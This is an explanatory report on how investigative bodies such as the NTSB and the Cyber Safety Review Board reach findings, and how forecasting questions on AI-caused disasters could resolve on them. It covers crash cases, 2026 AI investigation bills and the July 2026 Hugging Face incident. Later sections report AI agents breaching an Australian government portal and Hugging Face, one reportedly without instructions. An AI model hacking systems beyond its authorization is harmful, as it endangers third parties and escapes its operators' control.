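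Investigators normally publish a preliminary report about a month after an accident, giving early facts but no cause. In major cases they may also hold a hearing with sworn witnesses, and they place their evidence in a public file called the docket. Staff then draft a final report, which the Board's members debate at a public meeting. Homendy (2026), in *Opening Remarks on the Investigaton into the Midair Collision*, explained that the meeting on that accident was the first time members and staff had met to discuss the draft. The members question the staff and vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations.

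A party or anyone else with a direct interest may later petition the Board to reconsider. The petitioner has to bring new evidence or show that a finding was wrong, and there is no deadline. Courts will not hear an appeal, so only the Board can change a finding. In *Joshi v. NTSB* (2015), a case brought by the father of a pilot who had died in a crash, a federal appeals court held that it had no power to review the Board's report or its answer to a petition.

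Federal law also bars anyone from using the Board's reports as evidence in a suit for damages. This makes it easier for companies and witnesses to cooperate, because the Board's conclusions can't be used against them in court. Courts do admit the investigators' factual reports, but a jury has to decide the cause itself and may disagree with the Board. After a SilkAir Boeing 737 crashed in Indonesia in 1997, the Board concluded that a pilot had most likely caused the crash on purpose. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury blamed a part in the rudder and ordered its manufacturer to pay three families about $44 million. A question that accepts a finding by "the NTSB or a court" could therefore have evidence for both answers.

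### The Washington collision, date by date

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter hit an American Airlines regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport near Washington. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| January 29, 2025 | Collision |
| March 11, 2025 | Preliminary report and two urgent recommendations |
| July 30 to August 1, 2025 | Investigative hearing |
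| January 27, 2026 | Public vote on the probable cause |
| February 3, 2026 | Two members file written statements |
| February 17, 2026 | The Board sends the written report to the FAA |

The Board voted on the Potomac midair collision two days before its first anniversary. When it announced the vote, it expected to publish the final report "in the coming weeks" (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026). *NTSB Final Report* (Wood, 2026) notes that international guidance recommends a final report within twelve months where possible. Whether the Board met that target depends on whether one uses the date of the vote or of publication.

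Suppose a question had asked whether the Board would publish its final report by January 31, 2026. The correct answer would be No, because the published report contains statements that two members filed on February 3. But the cover is dated January 27, and the Board also called it the "January 27, 2026, report" in its letter to the FAA, so someone who had bet on Yes could have cited official documents.

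A question should name the date of the vote. The members vote in public on a single day, which the Board announces in advance. Bloomberg Government's *NTSB to Hold Jan. 27 Meeting on PSA Midair Collision* (2026) was published on January 12, so forecasters had two weeks to prepare. If the members adopt a report without a meeting, the question can use the adoption date printed on the report.

Counts of findings and recommendations can also vary. The Board counts 74 findings and 50 recommendations, a total that it confirmed to Congress in March 2026. The numbered list in NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) has 76 findings, because the last two repeat findings that the Board had issued in March 2025. A question with a threshold of 75 findings could therefore have resolved either way, depending on the count used. AVweb, an aviation news site, reported 48 recommendations on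 the day of the vote, and adding the two urgent recommendations from March 2025 to the Board's count would give 52.

### One cause or several

The NTSB's statement of probable cause for the Washington collision is a long paragraph. The board first cites the FAA for putting a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, not reviewing its routes regularly and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk of a collision. In the same sentence, it cites the air traffic system for relying too much on pilots to see and avoid one another.

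The Board then names several other failures as causes. The helicopter's crew did not keep clear of the jet. The control tower team was overloaded and lost track of the situation, and nobody warned either crew of the danger. The Army had not made its pilots aware of how far off their altimeters could be, so the crew flew above the route's maximum altitude. The Board also lists five contributing factors, including the airport's heavy schedule and the limits of the collision-warning equipment on both aircraft.

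Under this finding, a question on whether the Board would cite the helicopter crew resolves Yes, as does one on whether it would cite the FAA. A question on the *main* cause has no clear answer, because the Board lists causes without ranking them. AVweb wrote that the crash "resulted primarily" from the placement of the route. That is a natural reading, since the Board's statement begins with the route, but it is a journalist's interpretation.

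The Board can also exclude a cause that many people suspected. The helicopter was not broadcasting its position through a system called ADS-B Out, but the Board found that this had not contributed to the collision, because radar was still tracking the helicopter and the jet had no equipment to receive the broadcast.

Homendy believes that investigators should look beyond the last person to make a mistake. In her remarks before the vote, she called human error "a consequence" of deeper failures and quoted the engineer Nancy Leveson, who regards it as a symptom of a system that needs redesigning. She cited SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that broke up during a test flight in 2014 after a co-pilot unlocked part of its tail too early. The Board found that the probable cause was that the company that built the plane had failed to protect it against a single human error.

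But the Board does not always apply this principle. Investigators can trace almost any accident back through several causes, for example from a distracted driver to his employer and then to its regulator. How far back they go and which cause they list first are partly matters of judgement. A forecaster predicting the text of a probable cause therefore needs to know what the current Board members believe about blame as well as what happened.

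### Findings that other people rejected, or the Board withdrew

**EgyptAir Flight 990.** A Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic on October 31, 1999, killing all 217 people on board. The crash was in international waters, so under international rules Egypt had the right to investigate, and it delegated the work to the Board. The recorders showed that the relief first officer, Gameel al-Batouti, was alone in the cockpit when the dive began. He repeated "I rely on God" in Arabic, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, moved to push it down.

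Egypt's civil aviation authority rejected the idea that the relief first officer had deliberately crashed EgyptAir Flight 990 and argued that the elevators had probably failed. Investigators tested several kinds of elevator failure and concluded that none matched the recorded flight. In March 2002 the Board adopted a probable cause that attributed the crash to the relief first officer's "flight control inputs" and said that the reason for his actions "was not determined".

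Most news reports called the crash a suicide, but the Board did not. A question on whether the Board would find that a pilot had caused the crash resolves Yes, but one on whether it would find that he had intended it resolves No. A question that accepted a finding by "the responsible authorities" would have left its resolver to choose between the findings of two governments. The distinction between an action and the reason for it would matter even more for an AI agent, since investigators may be able to show from its logs which commands it issued and still disagree about why.

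On February 24, 1989, a cargo door tore off United Airlines Flight 811, a Boeing 747, soon after it left Honolulu, and nine passengers were swept out. The door was at the bottom of the Pacific, so the Board investigated without it. In April 1990, the Board adopted a finding that the probable cause was improper latching of the door, with poor maintenance and a weak locking mechanism as contributing factors.

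Later that year a salvage team recovered the door from a depth of about 14,000 feet. The damage to its latches suggested a different cause, and in March 1992 the Board issued a new report. The report attributed the opening to a faulty switch or wiring, which had let an electric motor turn the latches after the ground crew had closed the door, probably correctly.

A question on whether human error caused the accident could have resolved Yes in 1990, but the Board's own findings 23 months later would have shown that answer to be wrong. A question writer can avoid waiting indefinitely for possible revisions by specifying that the first adopted probable cause counts, as Polymarket did with the first GDP estimate for 2022.

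### The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was crossing outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, whom Uber employed to sit behind the wheel and take over if necessary, was watching a television show on her phone.

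The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and then as a bicycle, switching several times. With each change, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks.

The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber's engineers had programmed it to wait one second in such situations, so that false alarms wouldn't make the car brake violently. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever their system was driving. Vasquez began to steer less than a second before the impact and braked after it.

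The Board met on November 19, 2019, twenty months after the crash. It determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was looking at her phone. It listed these contributing factors:

- Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, poor supervision of its operators, and lack of measures against their growing complacency, all of which the Board traced to a weak safety culture
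- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing

"Did AI cause a death?" can be turned into at least three questions about this crash, and they do not have the same answer.

| Wording | Answer | Settled |
|---|---|---|
| Did a car under automated control kill a pedestrian? | Yes | May 24, 2018, by the preliminary report |
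| Did the Board name a failure of the automated system as the probable cause? | No | November 19, 2019 |
| Did the Board name the system's developer in the probable cause or the contributing factors? | Yes | November 19, 2019 |

The first wording is the quickest to resolve, but it ignores the cause, so it would also count a death that no driver, human or automated, could have prevented. The second matches what most people mean by "AI caused a death", but it misses Herzberg's death, which better software would very probably have prevented. The third counts her death on the basis of the company's management, not its code.

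Small changes in wording would reverse some of these answers. If the second question had been whether the probable cause would mention the automated system, it would have resolved Yes, because the Board cited Vasquez's failure to monitor that system. If the third had been about the software itself, it would have resolved No, because the Board described the software's errors in its numbered findings but left them out of the statement of cause. A question should therefore specify which part of the report counts and define AI, a term the Board's statement on Tempe doesn't use.

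Rules like those of the Metaculus malfunction questions, which exclude human failures to monitor the system, would rule out the Tempe crash. That exclusion may be too broad, because nearly every automated system has someone who is supposed to watch it, and after a disaster investigators will often find that the person was not watching.

An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash, and so would software that recognised pedestrians outside crosswalks. Both failures were necessary, and the Board chose to put the operator's first. If it had followed the reasoning it used for SpaceShipTwo, it might have begun with Uber's decision to rely on one bored employee as the last safeguard.

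### The Tesla crashes

Tesla's Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. In May 2016 a Tesla using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a truck crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. In September 2017 the Board found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention, caused by relying too much on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it had allowed him to stop paying attention for long periods.

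The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety and can order recalls, had investigated Autopilot after the same crash and closed the case in January 2017 without finding a defect. This is compatible with the Board's finding, because NHTSA was deciding whether the system was legally defective, while the Board was determining why a man had died. A question on whether "a federal agency will find Autopilot at fault" would have been open to dispute.

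In Mountain View in March 2018, Autopilot steered a Tesla out of its lane and into a concrete barrier. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, did not intervene. In its February 2020 probable-cause finding, the Board first named Autopilot, for steering the car off course "due to system limitations", and then the driver's distraction and overreliance on Autopilot. It listed Tesla's ineffective monitoring of the driver as a contributing factor.

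Under the table's second wording, the answer is No for Tempe and Williston but Yes for Mountain View. The driver was distracted in all three crashes. The difference seems to be that Autopilot steered the car towards the barrier at Mountain View, while in the other two crashes the automation failed to react to something in its way. If this pattern holds, the Board would be more likely to name an AI system that did something harmful than one that failed to prevent harm. But three cases are few, and other Board members may decide differently.

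### The crash in Katy, Texas

Early reports of crashes thought to involve automated driving can be badly wrong. After a Tesla hit a tree and burned in Spring, Texas, in April 2021, killing two men, local police said that nobody had been in the driver's seat. The Board concluded in 2023 that the driver had been at the wheel, drunk and speeding.

On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a road in Katy, near Houston, and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, aged 76. The driver, Michael Butler, told sheriff's deputies that he had been using an automated driving system, according to Jacobs's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home*. Four days after the crash, ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as "using an automated driving feature". The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened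 a special crash investigation on June 22, one of nearly 50 into Teslas with such systems since 2016.

On the same day, a Tesla executive, Ashok Elluswamy, wrote that Butler had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator to the floor. The Board's preliminary findings supported this account, according to Engadget's *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*. Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system, had been on, but Butler's acceleration disabled it, and the car was travelling at more than 70 miles an hour when it crashed. Butler said he had passed out. Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter in July, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla.

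A question that relied on "credible media reports" of a death caused by a self-driving car could easily have resolved Yes on June 23, and that resolution would now look wrong. A question that relied on NHTSA's crash data might also count the death, because manufacturers must report serious crashes if a driver-assistance system was in use at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. The published accounts don't give the exact moment Butler's acceleration disabled the system.

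The preliminary findings don't settle the cause either. The Board could still conclude that the driver relied too much on the system or that Tesla should have prevented a car from accelerating that hard on a residential street. Because the Board's finding of probable cause will be inadmissible in the family's suit, a jury may reach its own conclusion, perhaps before the Board does.

### How long a finding takes

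The table shows how long the Board took to adopt its first probable cause in these cases and in two recent ones, the loss of a door plug from an Alaska Airlines jet and the collapse of Baltimore's Key Bridge after the container ship *Dali* hit it.

| Accident | First finding | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|
| Washington collision, January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
| United Flight 811, February 1989 | April 1990 | 14 |
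| Tesla in Williston, May 2016 | September 2017 | 16 |
| Alaska Airlines door plug, January 2024 | June 2025 | 18 |
| *Dali* and the Key Bridge, March 2024 | November 2025 | 20 |
| Uber in Tempe, March 2018 | November 2019 | 20 |
| Tesla in Mountain View, March 2018 | February 2020 | 23 |
| EgyptAir Flight 990, October 1999 | March 2002 | 28 |

The Board took about 19 months on average to reach a finding. By the same calculation as for recessions, s, the chance that a finding arrives before the question closes, is practically zero for a one-year question, 48% for a three-year question and 69% for a five-year one. A better design is to ask about accidents that happen within the term and allow at least another 30 months for the Board to finish, which would have been enough in all eight cases. On the same basis, the chance of a finding on the Katy crash before the end of 2027 is about even.

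The Board probably gave these famous accidents more staff than usual. It had nearly 1,250 open cases in March 2026, according to the Associated Press' *NTSB member says he was fired without explanation by the Trump administration* (2026). The Washington investigation took only a year partly because its managers set an unusually short schedule. An investigation of an AI system could take longer than any of these if the investigators first had to learn how the system worked.

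### The removal of two members

The law allows the President to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In May 2025 Trump removed the vice chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat whose term ran to the end of 2026, without giving a reason. Experts told the Associated Press at the time that they could not recall a similar firing. Brown's lawyers at the advocacy group Democracy Forward date the removal to May 5 in one place and to May 6 in *Blocking the Unlawful Removal of the Former Vice Chair*.

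Brown sued in June 2025. Democracy Forward (2025) argued in an amended complaint that the limit on removal was constitutional because the board's members mostly do work like that of a legislature or a court and have little executive power. Brown also claimed that Trump had fired him because he is Black, which the White House denied.

The Supreme Court undercut the first argument on June 29, 2026, when it ruled six to three in a separate case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from removal. According to the law firm Proskauer, the decision overturned a 1935 precedent on which many independent agencies had depended. *Supreme Court upholds Trump's firings of the heads of independent federal agencies* (Viviani, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve was an exception.

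On October 31 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's suit. The fullest account is *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), from RedState, a conservative outlet that welcomed the result. Friedrich accepted that Trump had violated the statute but held that it could not bind him. In her view, Board members do executive work when they investigate accidents, assist law enforcement and issue binding regulations. She also found that Brown had not adequately alleged discrimination. A higher court could still disagree with her about the Board, though *Slaughter* makes that unlikely.

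By then Trump had removed a second member. Todd Inman, a Republican who had been the Board's spokesman at the scene of the Washington collision, lost his post on March 6, 2026, 38 days after voting on the collision's cause. The White House accused him of drinking on the job, harassing staff and missing meetings. Inman denied all of it and called his removal a "political hit job". FlightGlobal's *Firing of NTSB member Todd Inman comes amid battle in Washington* noted that Congress was then debating whether to require aircraft to carry equipment that receives position broadcasts, which the Board had long recommended and Inman had doubted was ready. None of the published accounts shows that his doubts were the reason for his removal.

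The finding on the Washington collision is the best available test of whether the pressure on the Board has worked. The day after the collision, Trump suggested that diversity hiring at the FAA was to blame. A year later, and eight months after Brown's removal, the Board blamed the FAA's routes and the Army's training, both the responsibility of Trump's administration, and did not mention hiring. Inman joined Homendy and Michael Graham in adopting the report and wrote that no single person or action had caused the crash. The members contradicted the President when he could probably already dismiss them, although no court had yet confirmed this.

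A president could also affect how a question resolves without changing any Board member's mind. The Board needs three members to act, and only three signed the Washington report. If removals and vacancies left fewer than three able to vote, it could adopt no finding, and any question waiting for one would resolve No at its deadline. A president could also replace members shortly before a vote, and Bloomberg Government's two weeks of notice would make this easy to time. This risk is probably small for an ordinary plane crash but would be larger for an accident caused by an AI system the government had bought or promoted. It applies equally to any federal board modelled on this one, including those Congress has considered for AI.

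## The Cyber Safety Review Board and the bills for an AI investigations board

The federal government has tried once to build an accident board for software. In May 2021 President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to create the Cyber Safety Review Board, and its 15 members started serving in February 2022. They published three reports on hacking and software flaws. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the members during a fourth review. Three bills from 2026 would set up new bodies for AI incidents, but only one of those bodies would clearly have to publish its investigators' findings.

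### Three reports in just over two years

Biden's order directed the Board to start with the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in an update to software that federal agencies used. DHS instead had it review a flaw in Log4j, a free piece of code that thousands of programs use to keep records of their activity. Log4j's developers disclosed the flaw, which let attackers take over other people's machines, in December 2021. The Board never reviewed SolarWinds, so a forecaster who expected a SolarWinds report because of the order would have been wrong.

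| Subject | Review opened | Report published | Months | Cause named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4j | February 2022 | July 2022 | 5 | An old flaw in the code |
| Lapsus$ | December 2022 | August 2023 | 8 | No single cause |
| Microsoft Exchange Online | August 2023 | April 2024 | 8 | Failures at Microsoft |

The Log4j report traced the flaw to a feature that a contributor had added in 2013. The Board said it knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw. A question on whether the Board would report such an attack would have resolved No, but whether one had happened would have been harder to resolve, because many companies had no duty to tell the Board about them.

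Lapsus$ was a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into large companies and extorted money from them. The report described the group's methods, such as persuading a phone company to move a victim's number to a hacker's phone. It covered many break-ins by several groups, so there was no single cause to identify, and the report would have settled few questions.

The Microsoft report came closest to a finding of probable cause. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of American officials, including the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo. The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and blamed a series of errors at Microsoft, but it could not establish how the hackers got the key. A question on whether the Board would blame Microsoft would have resolved Yes, but the report could not have resolved a question on how the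 key was stolen.

Critics had expected such a board to be too slow. Tatyana Bolton, who worked on cybersecurity policy at the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, said in its *Can NTSB-style oversight work for cybersecurity?* that "the timelines alone" would make a cyber version of the transport board almost impossible. The reviews were much faster than air crash investigations. The Log4j report appeared about seven months after the flaw became public, and the Microsoft report about nine and a half months after the State Department noticed the intrusion. For a question covering one year, these delays give an s (the chance of a finding in time) of 42% and 21%, or about 31% on average, while the transport board's s is practically zero.

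That calculation assumes that the Board takes the case. It took four cases in three years, and SolarWinds was not one of them. If the Board had had a 50% chance of taking any given case, s would have been about 16%.

### What the witnesses criticised in January 2024

Three witnesses discussed the Board's weaknesses at a hearing in January 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Tarah Wheeler ran a small security company. John Miller represented the Information Technology Industry Council, a lobby group for 80 large technology companies. Trey Herr studied cybersecurity policy at the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

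All 15 members of the Cyber Safety Review Board worked for government agencies or companies and served part-time. Wheeler said that if the National Transportation Safety Board worked like this, the people investigating a crash would be the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and an executive from Delta. Herr answered that a board whose members had no possible conflict of interest would know too little about the systems it investigated. He proposed a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. Some of the companies Miller represented valued the knowledge that security firms would bring, while others worried about competitors judging them.

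The Board had no subpoena power, so it could only ask for evidence. Wheeler thought companies were giving it superficial answers, but she wanted an independent agency to have subpoena power instead of the existing Board, whose industry members could have used it against rivals. Miller thought any such power was premature, because a 2022 law would soon require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS. Herr replied that the Board's investigations would provide much more detail than those reports.

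The witnesses agreed most on the problem that the Board had no duty to take a case. Miller and Herr both wanted published criteria for choosing incidents, and Wheeler complained that outsiders could not see how the Board chose them. Herr distinguished between independence in running an investigation and independence in deciding what to investigate. Question writers need a board with both, because if an honest board can ignore an awkward incident, questions that depend on its findings still resolve No by default.

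The Board had no basis in statute and existed only by presidential order. DHS asked Congress to pass *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), which would have made the Board a permanent part of the department. Senator Maggie Hassan counted at least 14 government bodies that already reviewed cyber incidents and asked why Congress should make another one permanent. Herr answered that the Board looked for causes without assigning fault, chose its own cases and could return to old incidents whose importance became clear later.

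Senator Richard Blumenthal noted that agencies and companies often ignore the transport board's recommendations, and the Board modeled on it would have had the same problem. Herr thought the problem would be worse for software, because no single agency regulates it, while the FAA is the obvious recipient of a recommendation about flying. This is a serious objection to the Board as a way of preventing harm, but it matters less to a forecaster, who can resolve a question on the Board's finding even if everyone ignores its advice.

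Wheeler also thought the first two reports were shallow because they recommended installing updates and using stronger login checks, which her industry already knew about. She parodied them as a crash report concluding that the pilot had flown into the ground and should not do so again. The Microsoft report, published less than three months later, partly answered this criticism by publicly blaming one of the largest companies in the world, even though the Board was part-time and had no subpoena power. But Microsoft had cooperated, and the Board could not have made a less willing company do the same.

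### The dismissals of January 2025

In late 2024 the Board began to review Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers working for the Chinese government broke into American telephone companies. On January 20, 2025, the day President Trump took office, DHS ended the memberships of all its advisory committees, including the Board's. Four Democratic senators, including Mark Warner and Blumenthal, later asked Kristi Noem, then the Secretary of Homeland Security, to reestablish the Board (ExecutiveGov, *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*).

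Suppose a question had asked whether the Board would publish a report on Salt Typhoon by the end of 2025. Judging by the Board's past speed, a Yes was quite likely before the dismissals. Afterwards a No was almost certain, because one memo had reduced s to about zero, even though the hack was real and the investigation had begun.

A statute would have made this harder, but by less than the witnesses in 2024 may have assumed. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can probably dismiss the members of a statutory board too, but he still cannot abolish the board. Its staff, files and legal duties would remain for the next members.

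### The case for an accident board for AI

The main argument for such a board is that AI companies largely investigate their own incidents and decide what to publish. Johnson (2026) reported in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the companies let in outside groups such as METR and Redwood Research, which test AI systems, but set the scope, terms and timing themselves.

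Johnson also describes a long delay that this control caused. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal that Australia's social services agency used. OpenAI learned of the breach in August. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the company told his government on September 10, in an email to a general inbox. A forecasting question on whether an AI agent would breach a government system by the end of June could have resolved No in July and looked wrong in September.

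Wheeler also told the senators that companies publish accounts vetted by lawyers and can take them down later when it suits them. She was about to fly with Alaska Airlines, days after one of its Boeing jets had lost a door plug, and said she would not want Boeing alone to write the history of that accident. If a question is resolved using a company's web page, anyone who disputes the resolution a year later may find that the page has changed or gone.

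The conditions industry set for cooperating could make a board less useful for resolving AI catastrophe questions. Miller's members wanted everything they gave the Board to be exempt from public records requests and from use in court. Those exemptions would encourage companies to talk, but they would leave outsiders with little evidence for checking a finding. The transport board protects its conclusions from use in lawsuits but publishes most of the evidence, so a board can, up to a point, encourage cooperation and still let outsiders check its findings.

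Classified evidence would cause a similar problem. Wheeler wanted the Board to avoid it altogether, partly because few people with the right skills have security clearances. Blumenthal doubted that investigators could understand attacks by foreign governments without classified evidence. If the proof that an AI system caused a disaster were secret, a public report might omit the finding that forecasters needed to resolve their question.

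### The three bills compared

Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act on September 24, 2026. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on November 18. Warner's Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act would create an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board and a separate public database of incidents. Congress had passed none of the three by early December.

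| Clause | Markey | Luttrell and Torres | Warner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body | Independent board | Board inside CISA | Risk Board and database at NIST |
| What opens a case | Major cyber incident or near miss | Majority vote of the board | Voluntary report to NIST |
| Subpoenas | Yes | None reported | No |
| Finding | Facts and recommendations | Causes and recommendations | List of causal factors |
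| Publication | Required | No duty reported | Required, usually without names |
| Deadline for each case | None reported | None reported | None |

Markey's bill copies the transport board most closely, including its five Senate-confirmed members and its limit on how many can come from one party. The new board would have subpoena power and a technical staff of engineers and malware analysts. ExecutiveGov reports that it would have to publish its findings and recommendations after an investigation. It would not assign legal fault or liability. The transport board doesn't either, but it still names companies and machines in its statements of cause, so this clause would not stop the new board from naming an AI system as a cause.

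The board would review a narrower set of incidents than the title suggests. In Johnson's account, it would review hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. ExecutiveGov describes a wider remit that includes other systems, "particularly" those that support critical infrastructure. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a private platform for sharing AI models, might qualify, but the breach of the Australian portal probably would not.

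The bill would also let people report near misses voluntarily and anonymously. These reports could help investigators anticipate a disaster, but they would be of little use for resolving a question about whether a particular company's AI system had nearly caused one, because they would not identify the system.

**The ROOT CAUSE Act**, the most explicit of the bills about causes, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board would determine what caused major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI, and suggest how to prevent them. It would have to publish its criteria for choosing cases, as the witnesses of 2024 had wanted, but it could still decline any case unless a majority voted to open it. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber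 Incidents* reports that the bill also has rules on conflicts of interest and access to information.

The main weakness is the board's position, because CISA belongs to DHS, the department that dismissed the last board. A forecaster would also have to predict the board's majority vote on whether to investigate. With a 60% chance of a vote to investigate and a 50% chance that an investigation would finish before the question closed, s would be only 30%.

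**Warner's bill**, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would place a Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and write best practices for developers. Its members would include officials and outside experts, some of them from AI companies. The board would not investigate anything, so its findings could not resolve a question about a particular disaster.

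The database is the part of the bill that could help resolve questions. Companies, academic researchers and others could report AI incidents to NIST. NIST's director would decide whether each incident belonged in the database, and in doing so would have to identify its causal factors. The bill lists three kinds: the AI system itself, how it was deployed, and how people operated it, including misuse. Almost the same distinctions made the Tempe crash hard to classify. One entry could list all three, so question writers should ask whether the AI system is among the factors.

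The database would have no investigators of its own. The director would rely on public reports and voluntary submissions, and would have to consult the AI system's developer before publishing anything about a safety incident. Entries would normally leave out the names of those affected, so forecasters might disagree about which of two incidents in the same month an entry described.

### Harms without a hack

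Suppose that AI-based hospital software calculated the wrong doses and killed a thousand patients, or that terrorists released a virus they had designed with an AI system's help. Neither event would involve breaking into a computer, so Markey's board would have no clear authority to investigate, and the board in the ROOT CAUSE Act probably would not either. Warner's database could include both, because the bill doesn't require an attack for a safety incident, which it defines as an event that materially increases the risk of an AI system endangering human life, health, property or the environment.

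An incident can meet that definition without anyone being hurt. A faulty update that made a system more dangerous for an afternoon might qualify. Under the bill, the director should give priority to incidents that would have a "high-severity or catastrophic impact", but entries don't have to include a death count. If a writer treated every entry as a catastrophe, nearly all of them would be false triggers.

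At the 2024 hearing, Senator Josh Hawley described a harm of this kind, the case of a man who killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to. Hawley asked whether families could sue. Nobody suggested that the Cyber Safety Review Board investigate the death, which was outside its remit.

A computer failure without an attacker is a harder case. In one week of November 2026, a fault stopped all flights in the United States, Microsoft's email went down and a software problem disrupted services at JPMorgan Chase. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) reports that the head of DHS attributed the failures to ageing computer systems, not cyberattacks. *AI Is Outrunning America’s Cyber Defenses* (2026), published by the minor website Freedom Bunker, reports that he also passed on an unnamed acquaintance's theory that new AI programs were overwhelming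 the old systems, though this account needs confirmation. The Transportation Secretary had just said that there was "no possible way" the FAA's AI planning software had played a part in grounding the flights. The two cabinet members had thus given the public different impressions of whether AI might be involved.

The ROOT CAUSE Act appeared that same week, and the headline of *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) linked it to the outages. The new board's power to investigate such an outage would depend on the definition of a cyber incident. Existing federal law generally defines an incident as something that puts a computer system at risk "without lawful authority". A company that breaks its own network with a bad upgrade has lawful authority, and so, arguably, does an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records using a password the hospital gave it.

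Other bills also have gaps. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let DHS order a company to shut down a dangerous AI system, requires companies to report incidents within 15 days. It excludes incidents during structured testing, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, and the Hugging Face attack began during a test. The AI Incident Reporting Act would cover AI models that try to evade human oversight, even without a hack. But according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*, developers would report to the Commerce Department and the most serious cases would go on to congressional leaders. Nobody would have to tell the public, so resolving a question would depend on leaks.

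### Which finding a question could cite

Markey's bill is the best of the three for a question about hacking by AI agents. The question could resolve Yes based on a public report from a board with subpoena power and some independence from both the companies and DHS. It should ask whether the report states that an AI agent carried out the attack without instructions to do so. Asking whether the board names AI as "the cause" would be riskier, since the published descriptions include factual findings but no formal statement of cause.

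The ROOT CAUSE Act could produce a clearer statement of cause, but question writers should not rely on it unless the final law requires publication. Warner's database would be useful as a second source for harms that the other two miss. A question could require a database entry that lists the AI system as a causal factor and a death toll from another official source. The director could still leave the incident out of the database, so this combination might miss even a well-known disaster.

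All three bills will expire if they are not enacted before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and their sponsors would have to introduce them again. A question that names a bill by its current number would then resolve No even if an identical bill became law a few months later.

Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). House Democrats have said they plan to investigate AI companies and seek new rules (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). That should help Markey's bill more than the other two. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. The President could also veto it, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds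 majorities needed to override him.

A new board would also need time to start work. The Cyber Safety Review Board published its first report 14 months after Biden's order, and its members did not need the Senate's approval. If Congress passed Markey's bill in July 2027 and the new board moved just as fast, its first report would appear in September 2028. Herr (2024) noted that the body that investigates air accidents took from the 1920s to the 1970s to reach its present form.

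## Which bodies could now declare or certify an AI catastrophe

While Congress considers an investigations board, the companies involved in AI incidents mostly establish the facts themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI admitted its models were responsible, and outside investigators then examined part of the evidence with OpenAI's consent. Three federal agencies have since defined this kind of event, but no agency publicly rules on whether a particular event meets the definition. A question that depends on such a ruling would resolve No by default, however serious the event.

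### How the public learned who attacked Hugging Face

The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack.

| Date in 2026 | Publisher | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An AI agent system had broken in; nobody knew whose |
| July 21 | OpenAI | The agents ran on OpenAI's models |
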